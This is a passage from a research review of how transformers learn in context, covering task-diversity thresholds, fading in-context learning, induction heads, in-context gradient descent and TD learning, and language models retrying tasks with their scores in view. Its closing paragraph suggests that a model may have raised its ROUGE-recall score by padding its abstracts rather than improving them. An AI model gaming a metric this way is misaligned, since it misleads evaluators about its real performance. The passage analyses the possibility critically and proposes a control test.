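A network trained on a finite list of tasks might learn only those tasks, or it might learn a procedure that also works on others. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this using a problem where they could calculate both kinds of solution. Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network sees up to 16 examples, each with an input x and a target y = w·x plus noise, and predicts each target before seeing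 it. The researchers drew M tasks from a normal distribution and trained the network only on those.

The predictor with the lowest possible training loss is the Bayesian mixture over the M training tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{mem}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i\cdot x_j)^2\right),$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. For new tasks from the same normal distribution, the best predictor is ridge regression, which fits w to the examples directly and shrinks it slightly towards zero:

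$$\hat{w}_{\text{ridge}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

Here X holds the inputs seen so far and y their targets.

For example, suppose w is a single number, the slope of a line. Training contained only the slopes 1 and 3, and the new line has slope 5. The memorising predictor settles on 3, the closest slope in its training data. With σ² = 0.25 and noiseless examples at x = 1, ridge regression estimates 4.0 after one example and 4.7 after four.

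With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and failed on new tasks. With more tasks, it behaved more like ridge regression and did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks. Its training loss was then higher than the memorising predictor's, which is the lowest possible on the training tasks. The training objective therefore did not reward success on new tasks, and slightly penalised the procedure that achieved it.

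Raventós and colleagues define the threshold by the effect of additional training, and they found it between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below the threshold, more sequences per task moved the network towards the memorising predictor, while above it they moved the network towards ridge regression. The threshold was the same whether the extra sequences came from larger batches or longer training.

The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of w doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This growth is modest compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the space evenly, which grows exponentially with the length. The threshold also depends on the network. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less room to memorise. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions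 worse.

### How widely the tasks must be spread

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the spread of the training tasks in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, because the number of tasks doesn't measure how similar they are. Each task was a list of ten numbers whose squares add up to 1, which corresponds to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. They trained the network on tasks from a cap around one pole and tested it on tasks all the way to the opposite pole.

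When the cap extended less than about 120° from its pole, the network did well only on tasks inside or near the cap. From about 120°, it did about equally well on tasks across the whole sphere. Noise in the targets moved the transition to about 135°. The experiments took measurements at 15° intervals, and no theory predicted the results.

A Bayesian predictor whose prior is limited to the cap cannot do this, because it gives zero probability to any task outside it. With a 120° cap, the opposite pole is 60° from the edge. Using the nearest training task there would give a squared error of 2 − 2cos 60° = 1, no better than always answering zero, while the transformer's error was far lower.

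But "out of distribution" overstates the gap between training and testing. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a cap of 120° covers about 94% of it, and a cap of 135° covers more than 99%. The network did equally well on the rest of the sphere only when its training covered most of the surface. It had partial success with much smaller caps of 45°, which cover less than 1% of the surface.

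Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 networks, varying the number of training tasks and how widely they were spread. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, while those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap of the sphere could learn new tasks only from within that cap. Networks could learn tasks from the whole sphere only when the training tasks were both numerous enough and spread widely enough. Collecting more tasks of the same kind may therefore improve a model's performance on familiar problems without making it more adaptable to unfamiliar ones.

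### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained models for up to 50 million steps on only bursty sequences. In-context accuracy peaked and then declined, even though copying a label from the context would have solved every training sequence. The decline was not visible in the training loss, which kept falling.

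Training can move a model away from a strategy that always gives the right answer, because log loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in that answer. Singh and colleagues suspected that looking up a matching drawing is slightly imprecise, since a transformer always spreads some attention over other parts of the context. Recalling a stored label would then allow a slightly more confident answer, and over millions of steps that could be enough for recall to replace lookup.

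More characters, a moderate Zipfian skew and wider networks all slowed or postponed the decline. Deeper networks showed no consistent advantage. Width helps, probably because the two strategies compete for space inside the network. When the training data allowed only in-context learning, wider networks were not consistently better at it, so width does not seem to strengthen in-context learning itself.

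Raventós and colleagues saw a similar reversal in regression. With too few tasks, their small networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The turning point came later with more tasks. Its timing was proportional to about M^0.47, where M is the number of tasks, so doubling M delayed it by roughly 39%.

### Strategies that compete and share parts

If models end up relying on stored labels, it is puzzling that in-context learning appears at all. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this puzzle in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer and shorter sequences, with two labelled drawings before the one to be labelled.

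They found first that the later strategy isn't pure in-weights learning. The network picks the label that it has stored for the character, but only if that label appears somewhere in the context. The table shows what each strategy would do if the character X had label 24 in training and Y had label 25:

| Context | Drawing to label | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is 24, Y is 25 (as in training) | X | 24 | 24 |
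| X is 25, Y is 24 (labels swapped) | X | 25 | 24 |
| X is 0, Y is 1 (new labels) | X | 0 | Guesses |
| Y is 24, Z is 25 (X missing) | X | Guesses | 24 |

Early in training the network answered 25 in the second row, and late in training it answered 24. Swapping the labels reveals this change in strategy. An experimenter who only removed the context might miss it, because the hybrid strategy still depends on the context and accuracy would fall in both cases.

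The two strategies share most of the network's second layer and differ in what the first layer does. This sharing helps in-context learning appear. On data that allowed only in-context learning, the network learned very slowly. When Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer of a network that had already settled on the hybrid strategy, it learned quickly. But once the hybrid strategy had fully formed, in-context learning did not appear even on data that had otherwise produced it.

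They summarised these dynamics in a small mathematical model, which learns four lists of numbers a, b, c and d by gradient descent on the loss

$$\left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2.$$

The starred lists are the targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one list by every entry of the next. In-context learning depends on a, b and c, and the hybrid strategy depends on d, b and c, so both benefit when b and c improve. The final term represents competition for the first layer by penalising having a and d at once. Because μ is positive, in-context learning alone cannot bring the loss to zero. The hybrid strategy is slower to learn because d is eight times as long as a.

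With hand-chosen settings, the model reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning. It also produced a brief setback in the hybrid strategy while in-context learning was forming, and Singh and colleagues then found the same dip in the transformer's loss. The model matches only the shape of these changes and does not predict when in-context learning will peak or how high.

It did make one useful prediction, that the faster strategy should win permanently if μ is zero. Singh and colleagues tried to create this condition by making the lookup easier. They put the exact drawing to be labelled in the context, instead of another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted in the small network, and in a 12-layer one for as long as they trained it.

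### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a more quantitative account. They compare a memorising predictor, which knows only the D training tasks, with a generalising predictor, which assumes the wider distribution that the tasks came from. The memorising predictor has a lower training loss but is more complex, since it has to store every task. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the trained network as a blend of the two, whose log odds in favour of memorising after N training steps are

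$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in loss. The second term is its disadvantage in complexity, estimated from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the predictions of trained networks. Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. With further training, the advantage in loss accumulates until the network memorises. More tasks make the memorising predictor more complex and reduce its advantage in loss, which delays the switch to memorising.

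They tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task and on a task in which the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. Across 72 sets of conditions with different network widths, context lengths and task sizes, they compared the blend's predictions with those of real transformers:

| Task | Measure of fit | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Share of variance explained | 0.97 |
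| Classification | Agreement | 0.92 |
| Urns | Rank correlation | 0.97 |

These scores include conditions that they had not used to fit the constants. They are impressive for three constants, though the formula starts with an advantage, because it blends two predictors that the networks were already known to resemble. Predicting when the switch happens is a harder test. Setting η to zero gives

$$N^*(D)=\left[\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

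which should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction in brackets would make the switch take four times as long. The urn networks followed the predicted curve for most numbers of tasks, but the last two switches came later than predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues had lowered the learning rate gradually during training, which kept the networks closer to the predicted path, and they think the late switches occurred because this effect weakened as training went on.

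The formula implies a different account from that of Raventós and colleagues of what happens above the task threshold. In the urn task, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising. On this view, the threshold is the point where the drift becomes too slow to notice in a normal training run. This evidence comes from the urn task, so it doesn't rule out a real threshold in regression.

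The two groups also disagree about the word "Bayesian". Raventós and colleagues call ridge regression non-Bayesian here because it isn't optimal for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that generalising can be the Bayesian choice if the prior favours simpler solutions. The dispute is mainly about assumptions, since both groups agree on how the networks behave.

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their formula covers only tasks where two predictors explain almost all of the model's behaviour, and that so far it describes behaviour only on sequences from the training tasks. They also consider compressed file size a crude stand-in for how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

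### What sets the thresholds

Circuit-level studies examine which parts of a network implement each strategy and how quickly those parts form. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from K Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. A network can either estimate the transition probabilities from the sequence so far or recognise which of the K chains produced the sequence and recall that chain's probabilities.

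They found two thresholds where earlier work had looked for one. Below the lower threshold, the memorising circuit forms before the generalising one can. Above it, the generalising circuit forms first, after a training time that doesn't depend on K. Between the two thresholds, the network generalises for a while and then memorises. Gibson and colleagues found that the length of this period grows as

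$$\Delta\tau\propto (K_2^*-K)^{-\gamma},\qquad \gamma\approx 2,$$

where K₂* is the upper threshold. Halving the distance to the threshold therefore makes the period about four times as long. Above K₂*, they expect the network to generalise forever, because it cannot reliably store and retrieve that many chains.

Here Gibson and colleagues differ from Wurgaft and colleagues, whose formula allows permanent generalisation only if the memorising predictor stops having a meaningful advantage in loss. No finite experiment can show that a network will never memorise, but enlarging the network's storage while keeping the data fixed could distinguish the two accounts. On Gibson and colleagues' account, K₂* should then rise. Wurgaft and colleagues found more memorising in wider networks, but they can explain this by a smaller penalty for complexity, so the result fits both accounts.

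In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study a simplified transformer on a broad class of tasks that require finding and combining items in the context. They prove that if the transformer's weights start in a certain small region of possible values, they stay there throughout training, so a few coordinates can describe the training instead of millions of weights. They use these coordinates to prove that the statistics of the data affect whether in-context learning develops. When several in-context circuits could solve the same task, the random starting weights determine which one forms, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes. Two training runs on identical data could therefore produce networks that adapt through different circuits.

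### Steering the outcome

If in-context learning fades because storing associations in the weights works slightly better, developers can preserve it by making storage harder. Singh and colleagues tested this in 2023 using L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. At suitable strengths, in-context learning no longer faded during their training runs, but the networks stored few or no associations in their weights. The penalty also worked when applied only to the image encoder or only to the layers that other research associates with stored facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers.

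Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, interfered with storage more directly. A language model represents each token (a word or word fragment) by a list of numbers called an embedding, which gradually comes to hold information about the token during training. Anand and colleagues replaced all the embeddings with new random ones every 1,000 training steps, so the network could not rely on what it had stored in them and had to work out each token's role from the rest of the sequence.

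The task was a simplified grammar in which the network has to tell nouns from adjectives, either by remembering each word or by using its position. With ordinary training, the network briefly handled words with random embeddings and then lost the ability. With resets, it became nearly perfect on random embeddings it had never seen. L2 regularisation did not achieve this, so it protects a weaker form of in-context learning that still depends on familiar tokens.

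Constant resets also prevent the network from remembering anything useful about individual words. Anand and colleagues therefore stopped resetting after an initial period. The network then memorised common words but kept its ability to infer the role of rare and new ones. By changing the length of the initial period, they could roughly control the balance between memorising and inferring.

They adapted the idea for GPT-2, an existing language model, by fine-tuning it for 2,000 steps while replacing about 10% of tokens with random embeddings. After each step they restored the original embeddings. The model became much better at completing simple syllogisms that contained an unknown term, and did about as well as before on ordinary ones. Standard fine-tuning did not produce this improvement.

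Changing the architecture is another option. In *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two kinds of learning conflict because a transformer encodes the context and the item in question in the same space. Their network encodes them separately and combines them at the end. It achieved both kinds of learning on Omniglot sequences and an artificial arithmetic task, under conditions where a standard transformer had to trade one for the other. The design has been shown to work only for questions whose answer is a single value.

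Chen and colleagues also found that a larger image encoder nearly eliminated in-context learning in standard transformers. A larger encoder makes each drawing easier to recognise on its own, which favours memorising. This result is compatible with the benefit of width that Singh and colleagues reported, because they widened the transformer itself, which gives both memorising and in-context learning more capacity.

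### Evidence from DNA

All these networks learned from artificial data, and most large models that learn in context were trained on human language. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether in-context learning requires training on language. They used Evo2, a family of models with up to 40 billion weights trained to predict the next letter of DNA.

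Each test used a hidden rule that turns one string of eight bits into another, for instance by reversing it or flipping every bit. Breslow and colleagues wrote the bits as DNA letters, gave the model 1 to 128 examples, and asked it to apply the rule to a new string. They used 100 rules and chose the letters at random for each test. For comparison, they gave the same problems to Qwen3, a family of language models, with the bits written as arbitrary digits.

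In both model families, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models exceeded 40%, and the largest Qwen3 model tested, with 14 billion weights, reached nearly 35%. A baseline that always gave the most common output from the examples was less accurate and did not improve with more examples, so the models must have used the relation between inputs and outputs.

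The comparison does not show that Evo2 is a better learner than Qwen3. Qwen3 copied a string correctly only 12.5% of the time in this format, but it does so easily when the examples have arrows and line breaks between them. Evo2 was trained only on long sequences of a few letters. Breslow and colleagues therefore present their result only as proof that Evo2 has the ability.

The result counts against explanations that depend on something unique to language. It is compatible with Chan and colleagues' explanation, because genomes also contain repeated and clustered patterns, and Breslow and colleagues accept that many kinds of natural data may share the properties that matter. Testing this explanation on DNA would require training models on sequences with fewer repeats, as Chan and colleagues did with characters.

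### From toy data to text

The clearest sign of fading in real language models comes from Anand and colleagues, who examined saved versions of MultiBERTs, a set of models trained to fill in missing words in English text. Early in training, the models' internal states indicated whether an unknown word was a noun or an adjective based on its place in a sentence such as "The dog is happy". Later in training, they did so no better than chance. For familiar words in the wrong places, as in "The happy is dog", the models came to rely more on the word and less on its position. Anand and colleagues also found that the ability to classify unknown words faded in Pythia-1.4B, a model that predicts the next token.

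This loss is narrow because almost every token that a language model processes in use has a trained embedding. Ordinary in-context learning evidently survives long training, because the Qwen3 models in the DNA comparison could still learn arbitrary rules from examples after training on 36 trillion tokens. They might have been better at it earlier in training.

One possible explanation is that text, unlike the toy data, constantly includes things that no model could have stored, such as the names in a new novel. In Singh and colleagues' sequences, the model could always rely on stored labels instead of the context. The hybrid strategy took over after about 20 million sequences, by which time the model had been asked to label each character about 1,600 times. Even a small amount of material that can't be stored seems to matter. In Anand and colleagues' artificial grammar, in-context learning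 appeared only when some words could be either a noun or an adjective.

The numerical results are harder to transfer because the formulas and thresholds all require a list of the training tasks, and nobody has such a list for a text corpus. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear even how to divide text into tasks. A threshold of about 16,000 regression problems therefore can't be used to estimate how many documents a language model needs. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, including the benefit of varied tasks and the risk of repeating the same material for too long. Developers can check for that risk by testing in-context learning on saved versions of a model throughout training, as Singh and colleagues recommended in 2023, because the training loss can keep improving while in-context learning gets worse.

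## What adapting networks compute internally

Because a network's answers can show that it adapts but rarely how, researchers examine its weights and activations, and sometimes change them to see what happens. Most of this work is on transformers. It also bears on whether training for prediction and training for reward produce the same internal mechanisms.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in its context and revises these lists layer by layer. To bring in information from other tokens, an attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each earlier one, then copies more content from the tokens whose keys better match the query. The matches depend on the context, so fixed weights can fetch different information in every run.

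### Copying what came next

An induction head continues a sequence by repeating what followed the current token last time. Suppose a model has read "Mira Voss sang. Mira" and has to predict the next token, and that the name "Mira Voss" never appeared in its training. The prediction takes two heads in successive layers:

1. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each token to the token after it. The list for "Voss" now also records that "Mira" came before it.
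2. In the later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "Mira". The best match is the token that has "Mira" recorded before it, which is "Voss".
3. The induction head copies "Voss" to its output, which makes "Voss" a more probable next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, so the model needs no stored knowledge of the name.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In every language model with more than one layer, most of this ability appeared during a short period early in training, when induction heads also formed. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. In small models, disabling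 the heads removed much of the ability.

Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads also account for most in-context learning in large models, where a head might match similar tokens as well as identical ones. Their evidence for large models is mainly correlational, as they acknowledge, so something else that develops in the same period could be responsible. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on artificial sequences. Disabling all induction heads reduced the performance of language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance, whereas disabling the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion weights became much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had another way to use the context.

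Induction heads take longer to form when training sequences are longer, but estimates of the delay differ. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that the time grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length quadruples the time. Gibson and colleagues derived a much slower increase for induction heads that average over all earlier occurrences of a symbol. Under their formula for networks trained only on the last prediction in each sequence, doubling the length from 256 to 512 symbols multiplies the time by about 1.8. Both groups used simplified tasks and networks, so neither formula gives a training time for a real language model.

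### Gradient descent without changing the weights

Fitting a line through new points takes more than repeating earlier tokens. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that a linear attention layer can do it by performing a step of gradient descent on the examples in its context. Linear attention omits the softmax, the operation that turns match scores into shares adding up to 1.

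Suppose the task is to find the slope w in y = wx from N examples, starting from w = 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate η, gives a new slope and a prediction for a new input x_q:

$$w_1=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i x_i,\qquad \hat{y}=w_1x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i x_q).$$

The last expression is also the output of a linear attention layer. Each example has key x_i and value y_i, and the query is x_q. The layer weights each y_i by how well x_i matches x_q.

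With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.3, the slope after one step is 1.5. For an input of 3, the prediction is 4.5, while the correct answer is 6. The layer also subtracts the new slope's prediction from each example's target, which leaves 0.5 and 1. A second layer with the same weights fits these remainders and adds 0.375 to the slope, so the prediction rises to 5.625. Each layer therefore performs one step, and only the numbers passing through the network change.

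To test whether training produces this construction, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions, even for inputs on a different scale from those in training. Its weights also matched the construction, apart from a rescaling that doesn't affect the output.

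*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) makes the agreement less surprising by proving that a single linear attention layer can do no better than one step of gradient descent. Networks with several layers have more options, and the ones von Oswald and colleagues trained did better than plain gradient descent. They also transformed the inputs from layer to layer, which made the later steps more effective.

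Real transformers use softmax, which changes the algorithm. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained single attention layers to classify points on a sphere from labelled examples. The softmax layer resembled a version of gradient descent in which examples closer to the new point count for more and the step size depends on how many examples are nearby. Their formula can also be read as a vote among the examples' labels, weighted by closeness, so whether to call it gradient descent or a vote among neighbours is partly a matter of taste.

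The evidence is weakest for language models. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesise that these models adapt in context by gradient descent, but expect their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. *The Illusion of Replacement* cites failures under shifted prompts, which are another reason for doubt. Von Oswald and colleagues also call their trained networks "mesa-optimizers", but these networks optimise only the fit to the examples in the context.

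### Temporal-difference learning, one layer at a time

In regression, every example comes with the right answer. An agent instead has to estimate how much reward will follow from a state when it may not arrive until many steps later. The value of a state is the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards discounted. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, improves each estimate by comparing it with the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The difference is the TD error,

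$$\delta = R+\gamma\,v(s')-v(s),$$

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, R the reward in between and γ the discount factor.

Suppose a corridor leads from room A to room B, then to room C and out, and leaving room C pays one coin. With γ = 0.9, the correct values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. All estimates start at zero, and each sweep adds the current TD error to every room's estimate:

| Sweeps completed | Room A | Room B | Room C |
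|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

News of the coin moves back one room per sweep.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a stack of linear attention layers can carry out these sweeps, one per layer. The context contains an entry for each recorded step, with a description φ of the state, a discounted description of the next state, and the reward. A final entry describes the state whose value the network should estimate. If the estimated value is w·φ, layer l makes the update

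$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\left(R_{j+1}+\gamma\,w_l^{\top}\phi_{j+1}-w_l^{\top}\phi_j\right)\phi_j,$$

where n is the number of recorded steps and α is a step size. (The corridor table uses α = n.)

As in regression, the network never stores w. After each layer, the place in each entry that first held the reward holds the remaining TD error. In the corridor, the first layer changes room C's number from 1 to 0 and room B's from 0 to 0.9, and the second layer uses these errors. A network that works this way needs three layers to give room A a nonzero value.

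Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. The layers shared one set of weights, which training could set to any values that improved the value estimates. Averaged over 30 runs, the trained weights closely matched the construction, again up to a rescaling. The same kind of network can also implement the residual gradient method, a rival algorithm, but training consistently led to TD learning. TD learning did not appear when every training task shared the same transition probabilities or the same state descriptions, so it too depends on varied tasks.

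### Why training might find these weights

For a single layer, Wang, Blaser and colleagues also proved that once training is in a set of weights that includes the TD solution, it stays there on average, but they did not prove that training enters that set. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) extended the theory to deep networks by proving that the TD weights are a global minimum of the pretraining loss for value prediction.

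The loss in this theorem is the size of the average update that training makes to the weights. It is zero wherever training would, on average, leave the weights unchanged, and such weights could still predict badly. Wang, Chandra and Zhang therefore prove separately that the TD weights predict well. With L layers, the expected error is at most γ^L times the largest value of any state. For γ = 0.9 and the 30 layers used in their experiments, this bound is about 4% of that value.

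The proofs assume linear attention and layers that share their weights, and they fix many of those weights in advance. They also require the context to list every state with its expected successor, and the minimum is exact only as the number of layers goes to infinity.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang trained some networks with TD learning and others on complete returns, the discounted sum of all the rewards that followed a state. Both groups ended at the TD weights, a result the theorem does not cover. In the group trained on complete returns, the TD algorithm cannot have come from the outer loop, which did not use it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues had observed in behaviour that the inner and outer loops can use different algorithms, and here the difference is visible in the weights.

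Nobody has proved that training must reach the TD weights. Under the theorem, they are one of the global minima, so there may be others. The 20 runs per method that ended at these weights all used small versions of a single test problem.

It is also unclear whether any of these findings hold for networks that choose actions. A network that predicts values receives a finished record of another agent's behaviour, so it never chooses what to try next. In that respect, its task is closer to text prediction than to RL², even though the researchers call the training "reinforcement pretraining".

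Two papers from 2026 remove some of the other restrictions. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary softmax attention. Each layer then makes a TD update that adjusts a state's value estimate using the errors of similar states as well as its own. The convergence proof requires attention to fall mostly on entries for the same state (more than 95% when γ = 0.9). In the experiments, the TD pattern in the weights developed only after attention had become fairly concentrated in this way. The TD weights are again a global minimum, this time in the limit where the context grows first and then the number of layers.

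Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, use generated steps in place of additional layers. Their network has one linear attention layer, which at each step writes an improved estimate of w into the context and then reads it back. In the corridor, three such steps would match three layers. Xie and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor set by the amount of experience in the context.

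The "chain of thought" in this proof consists of lists of numbers, so it is only loosely related to a language model's written reasoning. The proof that these weights minimise the loss also uses training data from a single task, so it leaves out the variety of tasks that TD learning needed to appear in the earlier experiments. However, the networks that Xie, Chandra and colleagues trained saw 5,000 different tasks.

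### Maps and marked memories

The TD studies began with a known algorithm and looked for it in the weights. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) instead trained a three-layer transformer to choose actions and then tried to work out what it was doing. They used the decision-pretrained transformer's training method, with records of exploration in 5-by-5 grids and branching mazes. Each location had a new random description each time.

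In the grids, the network was nearly optimal once the reward had appeared in its record a single time. It did much better than standard algorithms that learned the value of each action from the same record. In over 60% of tests, it took a shorter route than the one it had seen, compared with 2% for a chance policy.

Fang and Rajan first checked whether the network relied on learned values. In the mazes, they could read a location's value from the network's internal state only within two or three steps of the reward, so these values could not guide the agent from further away. In the grids, they could read values everywhere, but these values matched the straight-line distance to the reward better than the number of moves needed to reach it.

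Fang and Rajan then tested whether the network planned its route when it had to act, which would require information about the places along the way. But its choices depended mainly on memories of places near its current location and near the goal. When the researchers blocked its access to memories of the places in between, it could still choose correctly.

The analysis pointed to a different method for each kind of environment. In the grids, the network combined its memories into a map, computed the direction from its current location to the goal and moved that way. In the mazes, the best move was to go back towards the entrance from all of the 127 locations except the six junctions on the direct path from the entrance to the reward. While reading the record, the network marked the memories that lay on this path. At decision time it looked for a marked memory of its current location. If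 it found one, it took the branch that the memory indicated, and otherwise it went back.

To test this account, Fang and Rajan restricted which memories the last layer could read. On the direct path, the layer's choice did not change when it could read only marked memories of the current location, but the choice got worse when it could read only unmarked ones.

Fang and Rajan conclude that the strategy doesn't fit the usual division between learning values and planning with a model. This is true at decision time, but marking a path backwards from the goal resembles planning done in advance, with the result stored for later. The main analysis covers only the best of five trained networks, which learned from best-action labels rather than from reward.

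### Same behaviour, different circuits

Gibson and colleagues found that a single training set-up can produce different circuits. Some of their networks for predicting Markov chains used induction heads to count how often each symbol had followed the current one. Others averaged information about all neighbouring pairs of symbols into a task vector, a list of numbers that identified the chain. Both kinds of network predict well when given a long enough sequence from a chain used in training.

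Intervening on a network can show that it uses a piece of information, whereas a probe, like those of the robot hand's memory, only shows that the information is present. Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from chain A. The network's predictions then followed chain B, which shows that it uses the task vector.

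Which circuit a network develops can depend on its random starting weights. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on about 94 chains, varying only those weights. Some networks developed induction heads early, while others still had none after 50,000 steps. Accuracy on new chains would distinguish these two groups, but it does not reliably identify the circuit in general. In a simplified model, a task-vector circuit with the right architecture could also predict new chains optimally, so two networks could perform the same on familiar and unfamiliar tasks but compute their answers differently.

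It is unclear whether the two routes to adaptation produce the same internal mechanisms. Networks trained on prediction have developed induction heads, task vectors and steps like gradient descent, while networks trained to estimate value have developed TD learning. But the tasks in these studies differ as much as the training objectives do. A fair comparison would train the same network on the same tasks in both ways and then intervene on its internals. The most detailed analyses discussed here also leave out agents trained like RL², which have to gather their own information. Proofs that a transformer can implement a particular algorithm suggest what such agents might compute, but researchers would still have to find the algorithm in a trained agent and show that disrupting it changes the agent's behaviour as predicted.

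## Tests of language models that were never trained to improve across attempts

Small transformers can run learning algorithms on their context, but researchers chose the training data that made them do so. Language models are normally trained to predict text, and then usually trained with reinforcement learning on single attempts. To test whether a model trained this way can improve from its own experience, researchers show it its earlier attempts at a task with their scores and let it try again.

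### Past attempts and scores in the context

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, ran a simple version of this test. They added each answer to the context with a number labelled "Reward", and the model tried again with all its earlier answers and scores in view. In one variant, the prompt alternated between asking for an answer completely different from every earlier one and asking for one that would score higher. In the other, the model chose which of the two to do.

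One task was Game of 24, in which the player uses basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the problems when it answered once, step by step. It also scored its own attempts by rating after each step whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, so it received no outside information about its mistakes. Another task was ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, where the simulator gave GPT-4.1 mini points for reaching subgoals. Self-Refine and Reflexion are competing methods in which the model writes comments on its attempts before trying again.

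| Method | Game of 24, problems solved | ScienceWorld, points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent answers, best one counts | 49% | 75 |
| Reflexion | 44% | 74 |
| Self-Refine | 47% | 83 |
| Past attempts with scores, alternating prompts | 90% | 88 |
| Past attempts with scores, model chooses | 84% | 87 |

Both columns show the best result so far, which rises with retrying alone. But in Game of 24 the model also got 50 tries when answering independently, and a program picked out any correct answer, so retrying cannot explain the gap between 49% and 90%. Variety might explain some of the gap, because a model that avoids its earlier answers covers more possibilities even if it ignores the scores. When Song and colleagues removed the scores and asked only for different answers, the best results were significantly worse. Performance also dropped when they set every score to zero or kept only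 the last three attempts in the context.

The advantage was less consistent in mathematics competitions. On problems from HMMT, a contest for high school students, Qwen3-32B solved 33% with past attempts and scores, 23% with Reflexion and 17% with Self-Refine. Phi-4, a smaller model, solved 13% with all three methods. On another contest, AIME, Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode on did slightly worse with past attempts and scores (80%) than with Self-Refine (83%).

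In another test, GPT-4.1 mini had to reconstruct the abstracts of 30 papers from their titles alone. The papers were published after its training data ended, so it could not have memorized them. Attempts were scored by ROUGE-recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44, and Reflexion reached 0.46. When shown its past attempts and their scores, the model kept improving over 200 rounds and reached 0.59.

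This is the paper's strongest evidence that a language model can learn from a numerical score alone. However, recall does not penalise extra words, so longer abstracts tend to score higher. The model may have learned from the scores to write longer abstracts, or its abstracts may have grown longer regardless of the scores. Repeating the test with randomly shuffled scores would distinguish between these explanations.

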